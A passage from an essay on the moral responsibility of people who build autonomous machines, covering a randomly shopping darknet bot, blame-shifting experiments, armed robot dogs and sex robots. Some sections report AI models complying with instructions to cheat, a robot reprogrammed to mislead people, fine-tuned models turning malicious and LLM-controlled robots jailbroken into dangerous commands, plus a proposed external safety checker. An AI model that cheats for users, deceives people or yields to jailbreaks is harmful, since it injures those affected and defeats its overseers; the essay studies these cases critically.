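Leibo and colleagues have a stronger case when a program has no owner. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then manipulates a market, the victims may have nobody to sue. A court that could seize the agent's money and shut it down could at least compensate the victims and prevent further harm.

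Even here, the harm can be traced to a person who chose to release a program that could earn money, act without supervision and outlive its owner, and who did not arrange for anyone to switch it off. If that person is alive, the court should be able to hold them liable as well as take the agent's money. Otherwise a creator could escape liability by giving a dangerous program a bank account and leaving it to run.

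## Leaving a harmful choice to a machine on purpose

In October 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program they called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week and left it to run. The World (2015) reported that the program chose one item at random each week from Agora, an online market for mostly anonymous and often illegal trade, paid for it and had it posted to the Kunst Halle Sankt Gallen, a gallery in Switzerland.

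Unlike the manufacturer of a learning lift, who would prefer to know what it will do next, Weisskopf and Smoljo preferred not to know what their machine would do. Reben likewise built a robot that even he could not predict. A creator who deliberately leaves a harmful choice to a machine may seem less responsible for the result than one who makes the choice personally, but may also seem to be doing the same thing indirectly.

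### Twelve parcels from the darknet

The program bought 12 items in its first run, according to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), and the gallery put them on display. They included trainers, cigarettes, the *Lord of the Rings* books, a scan of a Hungarian passport and a Sprite can with a hiding place inside. The sixth order was ten yellow ecstasy pills from Germany. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* (2015) quotes a Guardian article in which a spokesman for Britain's National Crime Agency called the question of criminal blame "very unusual".

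On the morning of 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office of St Gallen seized the whole work. According to the artists' account in Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015), the office said it wanted to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger anyone. Three months later the authorities had destroyed the ecstasy, returned everything else and dropped the case against the artists.

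According to the artists' account, printed in The Independent, the prosecutor considered possessing the ecstasy a reasonable way to start a public debate about the questions the exhibition raised. The prosecutor also concluded that the public interest in those questions justified showing the drugs, despite a small risk to other people.

This is a justification, not an excuse. A justification makes an act acceptable, as self-defence does, whereas an excuse admits the act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame. The prosecutor did not cite the program's random choice of the pills as an excuse. Randomness mattered only indirectly, by making the exhibit worth debating. It could hardly have excused the artists anyway, because they knew what the pills were once the parcel was open. They could have called the police that day but put the pills on show instead.

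Kunsthaus Zurich describes the seizure as the first arrest of a robot, but police often seize objects such as guns and cars, and that does not count as arresting them. It also says it remained unclear whether the program, the artists or the gallery was responsible. However, Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* quotes a Guardian interview in which one of the artists, Smoljo, accepted responsibility for all of the program's actions because he and Weisskopf had run the code.

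In a post for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the legal scholar Ryan Calo recalled having already imagined a similar case, in which a woman programs a bot to buy her random things and receives something illegal. Criminal law commonly requires a guilty mind, and "she intended to surprise herself, not to purchase contraband". Calo thought such programs might lead to crimes without perpetrators.

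He was less forgiving when Splinter asked him about the artists. He presumed they had wanted something illegal to turn up because it would make the show more exciting. Wanting a bad outcome is not a crime, he said, but leaving the program on the darknet until it bought contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent".

Calo's two verdicts are consistent because the markets differ. A program that buys at random from an ordinary department store will deliver illegal drugs only if something very strange happens, but on Agora such a delivery was likely. If, for illustration, one listing in five was for drugs, the chance that 12 random purchases would include none is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. The artists chose the market, the budget and the delivery address, and left to chance only which of the things on sale they would receive, although the museum ZKM describes the program as shopping "uninfluenced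 by the artists". They also ran the program again in London at the end of 2015 and in Ljubljana the next year, when they had reason to expect that it might buy drugs again.

### "Why me?" and "Why anyone?"

A designer who builds chance into a machine can offer a more general version of the excuse that Calo considered for the woman with the bot. He can tell the person it injures that he did not choose her. He chose only that the machine should draw a number, and a different number would have left her unhurt. The reply is that he chose a device he knew would hurt somebody, so the fact that he did not choose her in particular does not excuse him.

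A woman injured by the machine can ask why it hurt her and not the man behind her in the queue. She can also ask why it hurts anyone at all. Its builder can truthfully say "I did not choose you", but that answers only the first question.

One robot might prick exactly every fifth visitor, while another pricks each visitor with a probability of one in five. Over 1,000 visitors, each will prick about 200. If uncertainty excused a designer, the random robot's designer would be less responsible than the other's, and it is hard to see why. Visitors might well prefer the first robot, since anyone who counts can let someone else go fifth. The random robot's one real advantage is that its operator cannot target a man he dislikes by placing him fifth in line.

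The designer of a robot that pricks one visitor in five has less harm to answer for than the designer of one that pricks everybody. This is because fewer people are injured, not because it is uncertain who they will be. The two reasons are easy to confuse because adding chance to a harmful machine usually reduces the number of people it harms.

A soldier who buries a land mine has the same excuse as Reben, because he doesn't know who will step on it. If a farmer steps on it ten years later, the soldier's ignorance is part of what her family objects to, since a mine can't tell a farmer from an enemy. Not choosing the victim can make a harm worse when the person who caused it should have been selective.

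The man who shot a stranger with only one chamber of his revolver loaded did not kill by accident, although he has the slightly different excuse that he made it likely nothing would happen. A gunman who shoots from so far away that he hits his target only one time in six has still murdered somebody if he hits, and nobody thinks the wind makes him less responsible.

The man with the revolver lowered the odds himself, which suggests that he was less set on killing than a man who fills all six chambers. His choice was also less dangerous, and so perhaps a little less wicked. But how bad a choice was is separate from whether someone is responsible for what it led to, and he is still fully responsible for the death.

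A lottery can be a good way to choose in other circumstances. Suppose smoke is filling the engine room of a ship, and one of six sailors must go in and close a valve or the ship will sink with everyone on board. Whoever goes will probably be burned. If the captain draws lots, she can honestly tell the loser that she did not choose him. He has little to complain about, because he knows why somebody had to go, and the draw gave all six the same chance and kept the captain from sending a man she disliked.

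If the captain could have closed the valve from the bridge, even a fair draw would leave her with no answer when the burned sailor asked why anyone had to go in. A lottery can be a fair way to decide who bears a burden when there is a good reason for someone to bear it, but it does not justify imposing the burden in the first place. Nobody needs to have a finger pricked in an art gallery, so the randomness in Reben's robot does not give him this kind of excuse.

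### Offering a finger

The consent of his volunteers gives Reben a much better defence. They know about the needle, and nobody makes them put a finger under it. A volunteer may hope to escape unhurt, so strictly speaking she has agreed only to the risk of a prick, but someone who freely accepts a risk cannot complain merely because it turns out badly.

Consent to a risk normally requires some idea of the odds of harm, and Reben says he does not know them. This hardly matters for his robot because the worst likely outcome is a small hole in a fingertip, and a volunteer who would accept a certain hole can accept any chance of one. A surgeon who told a patient that he did not know how often his operation killed people, and had never tried to find out, could not rely on her signed consent in the same way.

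A volunteer also consents only to the kind of harm she has reason to expect. If a dirty needle gave her an infection, she could fairly say she had not agreed to that. Reben therefore must be able to predict what kinds of things the robot may do, even though he has made sure he cannot predict any single prick. A creator who could predict neither could not tell people clearly what they were agreeing to.

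The land mine and the revolver fail this test because nobody asked the farmer or the stranger for permission. Even permission would not always be enough. If two friends willingly took turns with the revolver, most people would still blame whoever lent them the gun to do it.

### Whether a chance device decides anything

Reben writes that his robot "decides for each person it detects" whether to cause an injury. Deciding between two acts ordinarily means choosing one based on reasons for or against it. A judge deciding on a sentence, for example, considers the offence and the offender. If the robot drew a random number, the number had nothing to do with the volunteer, so the robot did not make a decision about her in the ordinary sense. The same would be true if it followed a fixed rule that depended on the millisecond at which her finger landed.

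The people who wrote the rules of football decided that a coin toss would settle which team kicks off, and it would be odd to say that the coin decided. Likewise, whoever programmed the robot decided that it would hurt some people and spare others for no reason connected with them. A robot that pricked only people who had been rude to it would come closer to deciding, because its choice would depend on something about the person.

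Weisskopf conflates randomness with autonomy in an interview for Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*. She says that the group's bots have "a certain randomness, or autonomy", so that they can act separately from the artists. The Random Darknet Shopper was autonomous because nobody approved each purchase. Choosing items at random made it harder to predict, but a program that always bought the cheapest item on the market would have been just as autonomous.

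Smoljo says in the same interview that they were trying to make a work of art "out of our control". They succeeded, but they were in full control when they chose to give it up. Tracing usually concerns people like the drunk driver, who would have preferred to keep control of the car, and someone who drank in order to drive badly would have even less of an excuse.

### Punishing people who delegate

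People blame someone less for a harmful choice if he delegates it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much less in *Shifting the Blame*. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to share, worth three Swiss francs each. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to himself and the second player and one point each to the other two. In some versions of the game, he could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split.

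The computer picked one of the two players at the bottom, who could punish the others by giving up one point to take up to seven from them. Both players had to state beforehand how they would punish every possible course of events, so the experimenters also learned how they would respond to events that didn't happen.

First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points. When they left the choice to the second player and he chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points and he lost 3.96. First players apparently expected this, since 56 per cent of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not.

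In another version, the first player could instead leave the choice to a computerised die, which everybody knew had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points, and those whose die picked it lost 2.98. Handing the choice to a die therefore cut the punishment by about a third, while handing it to a person had cut it by more than two thirds. Most punishers still held somebody responsible when the die made the choice, and the only person left to punish was the first player who had used it.

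The die also gives a small measure of moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced and Thomas Nagel developed for cases in which people judge someone by things outside his control, such as how a risk turns out. First players whose die came up fair lost only 0.56 points, though they had made the same choice as those who lost 2.98 and had taken the same risk with other people's money.

Resentment of the richer players explains little of this difference, because the second player also had nine points after an unfair roll and lost only 0.68. The punishers wrote down both numbers in advance, so they weren't losing their tempers over a bad roll. They must have thought, or at least felt, that the same choice deserved about five times as much punishment if it went badly.

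On average, their punishments were less arbitrary than this suggests. Someone who used the die faced a 40 per cent chance of losing 2.98 points and a 60 per cent chance of losing 0.56, an expected loss of about 1.53. That is a third of the 4.64 points lost for choosing unfairly outright, and using the die imposed 40 per cent of the risk that choosing unfairly did. The average punishment was therefore roughly in proportion to the risk, but most of it fell on the people who lost the gamble.

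Philosophers disagree about whether they should have, as they do about the two dog owners who both left their gates open. Susan Wolf takes a position between those who want equal blame for equal faults and those who think blame should depend partly on the result. She thinks outsiders should blame the lucky and the unlucky person equally, but the one who caused the harm should feel a special connection with it and hold more against himself.

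Wolf's view fits a designer's position well. Reben made all his choices before the needle moved, and his blame for them should not depend on whether the robot pricks a particular visitor. A designer whose needle robot pricks nobody on its opening night has been lucky rather than careful. The designer does owe more when the robot draws blood, beginning with a plaster and an explanation, but can owe these things without being any more to blame.

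#### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for responsibility. It starts with the probability of the unfair outcome before anyone moves, given how people typically play. Each player's responsibility is his share of the total increase in that probability, excluding any increase due to chance, because in their view only people can be responsible. In the simplest case, someone who raises the probability by leaving the choice to a die is fully responsible if the roll produces the unfair outcome, even though the roll raised the probability more than his decision did.

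The formula predicted the punishments better than its rivals, explaining 42 per cent of the variation, against 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each player's intention was. As an account of who is really responsible, it is wrong to assign no responsibility to a player who makes an unfair outcome less likely than people expected. If most first players would have chosen unfairly, somebody who rolls the die has improved the odds, so the formula assigns him no responsibility even when the roll goes badly. By the same reasoning, a man who loaded one chamber of a revolver and killed a stranger would not be responsible if he belonged to a gang whose members always fire a fully loaded one. He should not be judged against other people's bad habits, since he could have chosen not to fire.

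#### Blaming a powerless go-between

People sometimes shift blame to a go-between who could not have prevented the harm. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes a similar game in which the second player could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The punishers took more from these players than from second players who had no choice to make, and they punished the first players less. Second players who only started a random draw between the two outcomes did not receive this extra punishment.

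That result offers some reassurance to a gallery attendant who presses the start button on a robot like Reben's. She would be worse off if the robot gave her a meaningless choice, such as which hand to prick, because visitors might then blame her for an injury she could not prevent.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Handing a choice to a machine may also change what people are willing to choose. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies, published in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the main task, in which participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it in one of three ways.

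| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing the data to train the machine on | About half |
| By setting a goal for the machine | 12–16% |

Participants who chose training data could pick the records of a player who always told the truth, one who sometimes cheated, or one who reported a six every time. Those who set a goal used a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

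The pattern fits the idea that people want deniability, meaning that they can benefit from a lie without having told it. Someone who instructs a machine to report a six when the die shows a two has spelled out the lie, while someone who moves a slider towards profit can tell himself that the machine worked out the rest. But false reports are the only way to earn more from a given roll, so he can predict what kind of act the machine will carry out, even though he doesn't have to think about it.

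Deniability may not account for the whole drop from 95 per cent to 12–16 per cent. Participants may have taken the words "maximize profit" at one end of the scale as a sign that the experimenters regarded profit as a legitimate aim. The scale also allowed intermediate settings, and someone who chose one near the middle was probably counted as dishonest without wanting to cheat on every roll. However, between a third and a half of the participants who set a goal cheated as much as they could.

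In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words for a language model and for a human agent. There was only some evidence that they asked the model for more dishonesty, but the model was much more likely to comply when they did ask for it. When an instruction called for full dishonesty in the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human agents 42 per cent, even though the humans could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. In a game about declaring income for tax, GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time.

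Someone who delegates a harmful choice to another person has somebody to blame, but that person may refuse, out of conscience or fear of punishment. Fear may have mattered a good deal in the Zurich experiment. About 60 per cent of the second players who received the choice picked the fair split when others could punish them, compared with only about one in six when nobody could, though very few players were in the latter position. A die cannot refuse, and the language models refused much less often than people did.

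Companies have since replaced those models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The most effective safeguard the researchers found was a sentence in the user's own instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. This safeguard does not help when the user hopes the machine will cheat, because that user will not write the sentence.

These experiments involved small sums of money and no serious harm. The institute notes that cheating in the die-roll task correlates with fare dodging and dishonest selling, but a person who would let a machine inflate a die roll might well refuse to let it injure somebody. The institute also mentions a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, creating a shortage that pushed fares up. That case shows that a vague goal can lead to real harm, but not that anybody at the company kept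 the goal vague to avoid having to ask for the harm.

The experiments also can't establish that people who delegate are less responsible, since those who punished them less may have been mistaken. In the Zurich game with the die, this leniency made leaving the choice to chance the most profitable option. After punishment, the first player could expect 5.07 points from using the die, 4.82 from choosing fairly and 4.36 from choosing unfairly. This suggests that a court that accepted chance as an excuse would give designers of harmful machines a similar incentive to leave choices to chance, which they could easily do by adding a random number to a program.

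## Building machines for harmful or contested tasks

A designer whose machine selects its victims at random still has to explain why he built it, and sometimes he has a good reason. A weapons engineer, an inventor of sex robots, a manufacturer of robot dogs and a safety researcher may all build something that hurts people, or that other people think should not exist, but they would defend it in different ways.

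### Four kinds of machine

Some machines are designed to harm. An army may prefer that the enemy stay out of a minefield, but mines deter entry because they can injure people. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision, are also designed to harm.

People dispute whether the purpose of some other machines is acceptable. Manufacturers sell sex robots, for example, to give buyers pleasure, but critics believe the robots will teach men to treat women as objects. An engineer could not settle this dispute by inspecting the robots.

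A dual-use technology can serve both acceptable and harmful purposes. A four-legged robot that can climb stairs to look for a gas leak can also carry a rifle up them. Unlike a land mine, such a robot can be useful without being able to hurt anyone.

Researchers also build machines that do harm in tests to prevent harm elsewhere. In 2010 Borut Povše of the University of Ljubljana had an industrial robot arm hit six colleagues on the forearm at different strengths and asked them how much it hurt. Measurements like these help show how hard a robot can safely bump into the people working beside it. The researchers who trained language models to write insecure code also made a harmful machine in order to study it, and companies do the same when they test how well AI agents can hack.

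Reben's robot has the same function as a land mine but does about as little damage as the arm in Ljubljana. A machine can also become a weapon after its creator has sold it, for example when somebody bolts a gun to a robot dog.

### Blaming only the user

Builders often defend themselves by saying that tools are neutral. The argument runs:

1. A machine has no purposes of its own.
2. The same machine can serve good or bad purposes, depending on who uses it.
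3. Only the person who chooses a bad purpose does wrong.
4. Therefore nobody does wrong by building a machine, whatever other people do with it.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, agree that robots are "simply tools" but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Because a robot cannot be responsible for what it does, humans must be, including the roboticists who design it.

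The argument is weak because builders choose purposes too. Reben's metal arm was more or less neutral until he gave it a needle and programmed it to prick fingers.

Autonomy weakens the argument further because an autonomous machine selects its actions by rules or training that its creator supplied, whereas a hammer's user directs each swing. Suppose an owner tells a household robot to "deal with" a burglar, and the robot pushes the burglar down the stairs. The owner gave a careless order, but the creator made a machine that would carry it out that way.

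The builder of a useful general-purpose machine does not do wrong merely because one buyer misuses it, but this claim is much weaker than the one in the argument.

### Someone else will build it

A builder may admit that a machine is harmful and say that refusing to build it would be pointless:

1. If I refuse, somebody else will build a machine that does just as much harm.
2. So my building it makes no difference to the amount of harm.
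3. Building a harmful machine is wrong only if it makes a difference to the amount of harm.
4. Therefore it is not wrong for me to build it.

Zimmerman's two assassins are a counterexample to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a difference to the outcome. Neither assassin makes any difference to whether the victim dies, so on that view neither has done anything wrong.

In an example by Bernard Williams, a chemist called George needs work and hears of a job developing chemical weapons. He believes such weapons are wrong, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams used the case to argue that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, not only for how things turn out. If George took the job and worked as slowly as he could, his defence would be that he was reducing the harm, which is different from saying that it would have happened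 anyway.

Builders also tend to overestimate how easily others could replace them. The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026), a Reuters investigation, traces the most successful robot dogs of the Chinese company Unitree to openly published research that the US Army funded. Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series matched it almost "to the millimeter". Unitree's Go2 went on sale in 2023 for $1,600, and the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Ghost Robotics, the company of another researcher from the Army program, makes tougher, more expensive robots in smaller numbers for US special forces.

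A company that refuses to supply an army can therefore expect a rival to do so. But the American researchers were harder to replace, because Unitree built on their work and might have needed years longer without it. If armed robot dogs injured 100 people a year, a two-year delay would prevent 200 injuries.

The argument that somebody else will build the machine anyway also has a strange result when everyone accepts it. Ten companies could each build a harmful machine because the other nine would, and by this argument none would be to blame. If they could all agree to refuse, its premise would no longer be true.

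### Preventing something worse

George's plan to work slowly depends on a better argument:

1. Without this machine, people will suffer a certain amount of harm.
2. With it, they will suffer less.
3. There is no gentler way to achieve the same reduction.
4. It is permissible to cause some harm in order to prevent more when there is no gentler way.
5. Therefore it is permissible to build the machine.

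The robot arm in Ljubljana is an easy case. It left six volunteers with sore forearms, and the results could spare factory workers much worse injuries. But the comparison of harms would be the same if the arm had hit six passers-by, which would have been assault. The argument also needs a premise about the people who suffer the lesser harm, such as that they agreed to it or have no right against it.

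It is also easy to overlook how the machine affects people's behavior. Semafor's *Worker backlash over ‘flash bang’ grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* describes a planned sale by Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by Hyundai, to a supplier of police equipment. Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, would have carried devices that stun people with a loud bang and a bright flash. A former employee said the company's ethics committee approved the deal at first, after considering that the robot could make some situations safer for the police.

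Sending in a robot first might well make each raid safer, but it could still lead to more injuries if officers use flash bangs more often as a result. Suppose officers use them in 100 raids a year and hurt somebody in five. If a robot places the devices more accurately and halves the risk, but officers use it in 300 raids because they no longer have to go in themselves, it will hurt people in seven or eight. Critics of autonomous weapons similarly worry that commanders will order more attacks if none of their own soldiers can die.

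### Helping somebody else do wrong

The case against the builder usually relies on complicity, which means sharing in a wrong that another person commits:

1. Someone uses a machine to do wrong.
2. The builder helped by supplying it.
3. The builder knew, or should have known, that users were likely to do this.
4. A person who knowingly or carelessly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it.
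5. Therefore the builder shares responsibility for what the user did.

As it stands, the argument implies that too many people are to blame. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be nearly certain that somebody will stab someone with one, but hardly anyone holds it responsible. It cannot tell which buyer will do it, very few buyers do, and the rest need knives for cooking. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting threats at his wife can see that this buyer may be dangerous and could easily refuse the sale.

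Robot makers are usually somewhere between the knife company and the shopkeeper. Boston Dynamics employees feared that police would use the company's robot with flash bangs against protesters. According to Semafor, a company spokesperson replied that the deal prohibited this and that the robot was only for hostage situations and armed or barricaded suspects. The employees doubted that the company could control what officers did once they had the robot. One mentioned a toddler who had been critically injured ten years earlier when a flash bang landed in his cot during a raid that did not involve a Boston Dynamics robot.

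The employees had the better argument, and Boston Dynamics cancelled the sale. A contract that forbids misuse makes a seller less complicit only if the seller can detect misuse and act on it. The employees also knew what sort of customer would use the robot and what it would carry, far more than a knife company knows about its buyers.

### Foreseeing misuse without intending it

Many philosophers think it matters whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, turns this into a test. An act that has both a good effect and a bad one is permissible if it meets four conditions:

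1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the person achieves the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A doctor may, for example, give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain while foreseeing that it could shorten her life, but may not kill her to end the pain.

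Suppose a company sells 1,000 robot dogs for inspecting gas pipes and expects five buyers to attach guns to them. Selling a walking robot is not wrong in itself, the company wants it to find leaks, and the guns don't help with that. The sale is therefore permissible if finding the leaks is worth the risk from the five armed robots. The war ethicist Michael Walzer added that people must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if they must sacrifice something to do so. If that is right, a company that never asks buyers what they want the robot for acts wrongly, even if it hopes that nobody will arm one.

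A company's good intentions are harder to believe when it profits from the bad effect. If most customers bought its robots because they were good at carrying guns, its business would depend on the guns. Insisting that it wanted only the money would be no more convincing than artists insisting that they had hoped to get something else from a market full of drugs.

The doctrine of double effect does not justify building a machine to hurt people. Reben wanted to start a debate, and his robot does this by drawing blood, so the harm is his means. The blows in Ljubljana were also a means, because they caused the pain the researchers wanted to measure. Both projects are justified because the volunteers agreed and the injuries were slight.

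The doctrine also wasn't designed for misuse. The doctor gives the morphine herself, whereas the robot company harms nobody unless a buyer chooses to misuse the robot. On Kiener's view, the company may still have to answer for selling to that buyer, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when someone else is responsible too. Many people feel, however, that the buyer's choice reduces the company's responsibility.

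### The Campaign Against Sex Robots

Kathleen Richardson of De Montfort University in Leicester helped to launch the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015, with the campaign against autonomous weapons as its model. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, reconstruct her argument like this:

1. Relations between prostitutes and their clients are ethically problematic, especially because clients treat the prostitutes as objects.
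2. Developers are modelling relations between people and sex robots on those relations.
3. Therefore relations with sex robots will be ethically problematic too.
4. Therefore people should campaign against sex robots.

For the second step, Richardson relies on David Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots*, which compares buying a sex robot with paying a prostitute. Such a robot presumably cannot suffer from how its owner treats it, so Danaher and his colleagues take her main worry to be that owners will come to treat other people with less empathy. Gizmodo quotes the campaign's own claim that developing sex robots "will further reduce human empathy".

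Danaher and his colleagues object that Richardson describes only the worst of sex work. They cite research in which a minority of clients are violent and many want intimacy. They add that customers may also ignore the feelings of a massage therapist or a carpenter, yet nobody bans massage or carpentry for that reason. But they acknowledge that even if Richardson is wrong about prostitution, she could still be right that sex robots will make men treat women worse.

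There is little evidence on whether sex robots would reduce sexual violence. Some people argue that a man who acts out violent fantasies on a robot will be less likely to act them out on a woman. Richardson replies that sex dolls and vibrators are already common and prostitution has not declined. This reply is weak because prostitution might have grown more without them. Danaher and colleagues compare the question with research on pornography and sexual violence, where some studies found an increase, some a decrease and others no clear effect. They conclude that it is too early to tell what effect sex robots would have.

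This uncertainty matters more if the campaign wants a ban, which would need strong evidence, than if it wants designers to think about the ethics of their work, which would need hardly any. Some of Richardson's statements suggested the first aim and some the second. Danaher and his colleagues prefer to regulate particular features. They discuss a robot called Roxxxy, whose makers advertised a personality named "Frigid Farah" that shows reluctance when its owner makes advances. A regulator could forbid that setting and still allow the robot, whose owners might include disabled people with few other opportunities for sex and couples who want sex at different times.

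Their main reason for rejecting the campaign is that the harm would be indirect. Stopping an autonomous weapon directly prevents a killing, but a sex robot could harm women only through what its owner later chose to do, and they think it is usually wasteful to campaign against a technology over indirect harm. The same argument would apply to guns, since a gun in a shop harms nobody until a buyer chooses to fire it, yet many countries sensibly restrict guns. The relevant difference is that there is stronger evidence that some gun owners will choose to harm people, so the case for banning sex robots would improve if good studies found that their owners became more violent.

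The dispute later moved towards design. Inverse's *Anti-Sex Robot Activists Might Be Wrong About the Future* reported that the campaign had gone from seeking an outright ban to asking academics to consider the issues, though two of its representatives challenged Danaher's description of it at a public event in London. In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher modelled his response to bad sex robots on feminist pornography. In Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*, Kate Devlin called a machine "a blank slate" and asked why a sex robot should have to be male or female. Hancock (2020), in *Should society accept sex robots?*, accused Richardson and others of using radical feminism and hostility to the sex industry to promote criminalising the robots.

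A machine is no longer a blank slate once someone has designed it. Even a builder who thinks Richardson is wrong about sex robots in general would have to decide whether to include a setting like Frigid Farah, and could not blame the owner for its existence.

### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield wanted to know whether a robot that helps people is safe from misuse. They placed two humanoid Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, in an arena where two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red robot played a human who did not know which button was right, and a blue robot was her assistant and did know.

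About once a second, the blue robot worked out which button the "human" was approaching and considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. It predicted where both of them would end up after each action, on the assumption that the human would always go where it pointed. It then gave each of them a score between 0 and 1 for being far from the wrong button:

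*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance from the wrong button. Someone standing on it would score about 0.08, and someone a metre away would score more than 0.99. The robot chose the action with the best result, and a single line of code determined whose score counted.

| What the robot maximised | If the human approached the right button | If the human approached the wrong button |
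|---|---|---|
| The human's score | Did nothing | Pointed to the right one |
| Its own score | Went to the right one itself | Went to the right one itself |
| The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong one | Did nothing |

The robot needs the same abilities to mislead someone as to help her. It has to know which button is correct, foresee what she will do and know how to influence her. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that developing an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one.

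The experiment makes this look somewhat easier than it usually is. A real person would stop trusting the robot after losing a few times. The robot also had an explicit score that a programmer could reverse, which a neural network lacks. But fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can also make it malicious, and this is not much harder for someone with access to the model.

A proof that a robot's program is safe no longer applies once somebody edits the program. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had verified that a model of a similar decision system chose actions that kept people out of harm's way when it could. That proof would not cover an altered system. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if the rules had changed. They thought this would not stop a determined designer,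 and called for legislation.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposely deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Meanwhile, misuse became easier. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree Go2, to accept dangerous commands with cleverly worded requests, without changing any code.

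### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Open Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their robots (Open Robotics, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, 2022). That July, a video had shown a Unitree robot dog firing a weapon, reportedly after a Russian hoverbike maker had armed it (Military Times, 2022).

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signatories pledge not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that controls them, and not to support others who do. They say they will review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They say they do not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

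Boston Dynamics cited the pledge as its reason for abandoning the flash-bang sale, but its own ethics committee had not seen it as an obstacle, so the pledge cannot have been very clear. Employee protests seem to have done more to stop the sale than the committee did. After reports that the Department of Homeland Security was buying Spot, the company told WHDH (*ICE purchasing Boston Dynamics robots to support operations*, 2026) that the robots typically do jobs such as detecting gas and inspecting suspicious packages, and that it strictly prohibits arming them. The open letter also warns that people could use robots to invade civil rights or intimidate others, but its pledge covers only weapons, so an unarmed robot that frightened people during an immigration raid would not break it.

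Unitree's record is much worse. In May 2024 Chinese state television broadcast a video of Unitree's B1 robot dogs in exercises by China and Cambodia. War on the Rocks reports that the robots carried assault rifles. According to the research company Kharon, a soldier in the video said the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. DW reports that Beijing "firmly opposes" the claim of military links. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of another Unitree model had appeared in military drills only weeks before the company presented it.

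Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and footage of a soldier with an armed B1 does not establish who attached the rifle or whether the company knew. An army could also buy robots through a dealer. However, Unitree promised to review its customers where possible, and it has had good reason to do so since the first broadcast. If each review took an hour, checking the buyers of 18,000 robots a year would take about ten full-time staff, which a company worth around $9 billion could afford. But Unitree might be unable to publish its findings. An analyst quoted by Kharon said Chinese rules on military information would make it illegal for the company to disclose details of how the army uses its robots.

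The pledge therefore has little force against governments, the customers most likely to want armed robots. It has no penalties or inspectors, and a signatory under pressure from its own government may not be free to refuse. Boston Dynamics had the advantage of employees who found out about a sale in time and were willing to object.

### A checker that never hears the request

A ban would be hard to enforce partly because a robot dog looks the same whether it is going to a gas leak or a battlefield. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on when countries can jointly control a dual-use technology. Control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology is deeply embedded in both, a combination Vaynman and Volpe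 call the "dead zone". Robot dogs are probably moving into this zone.

The three Princeton researchers propose building a safety check into the robot itself. In a robot run by a language model, a user normally makes a request, the model plans how to carry it out, and the commands go straight to the motors. Even with safety training, the model is meant to be helpful, so a clever user may be able to get it to do something dangerous. The Asimov Box is a second system between the model and the motors. It receives the planned commands over a one-way link and checks them against rules, without seeing the user's request. It can then pass the commands on, change them or block them.

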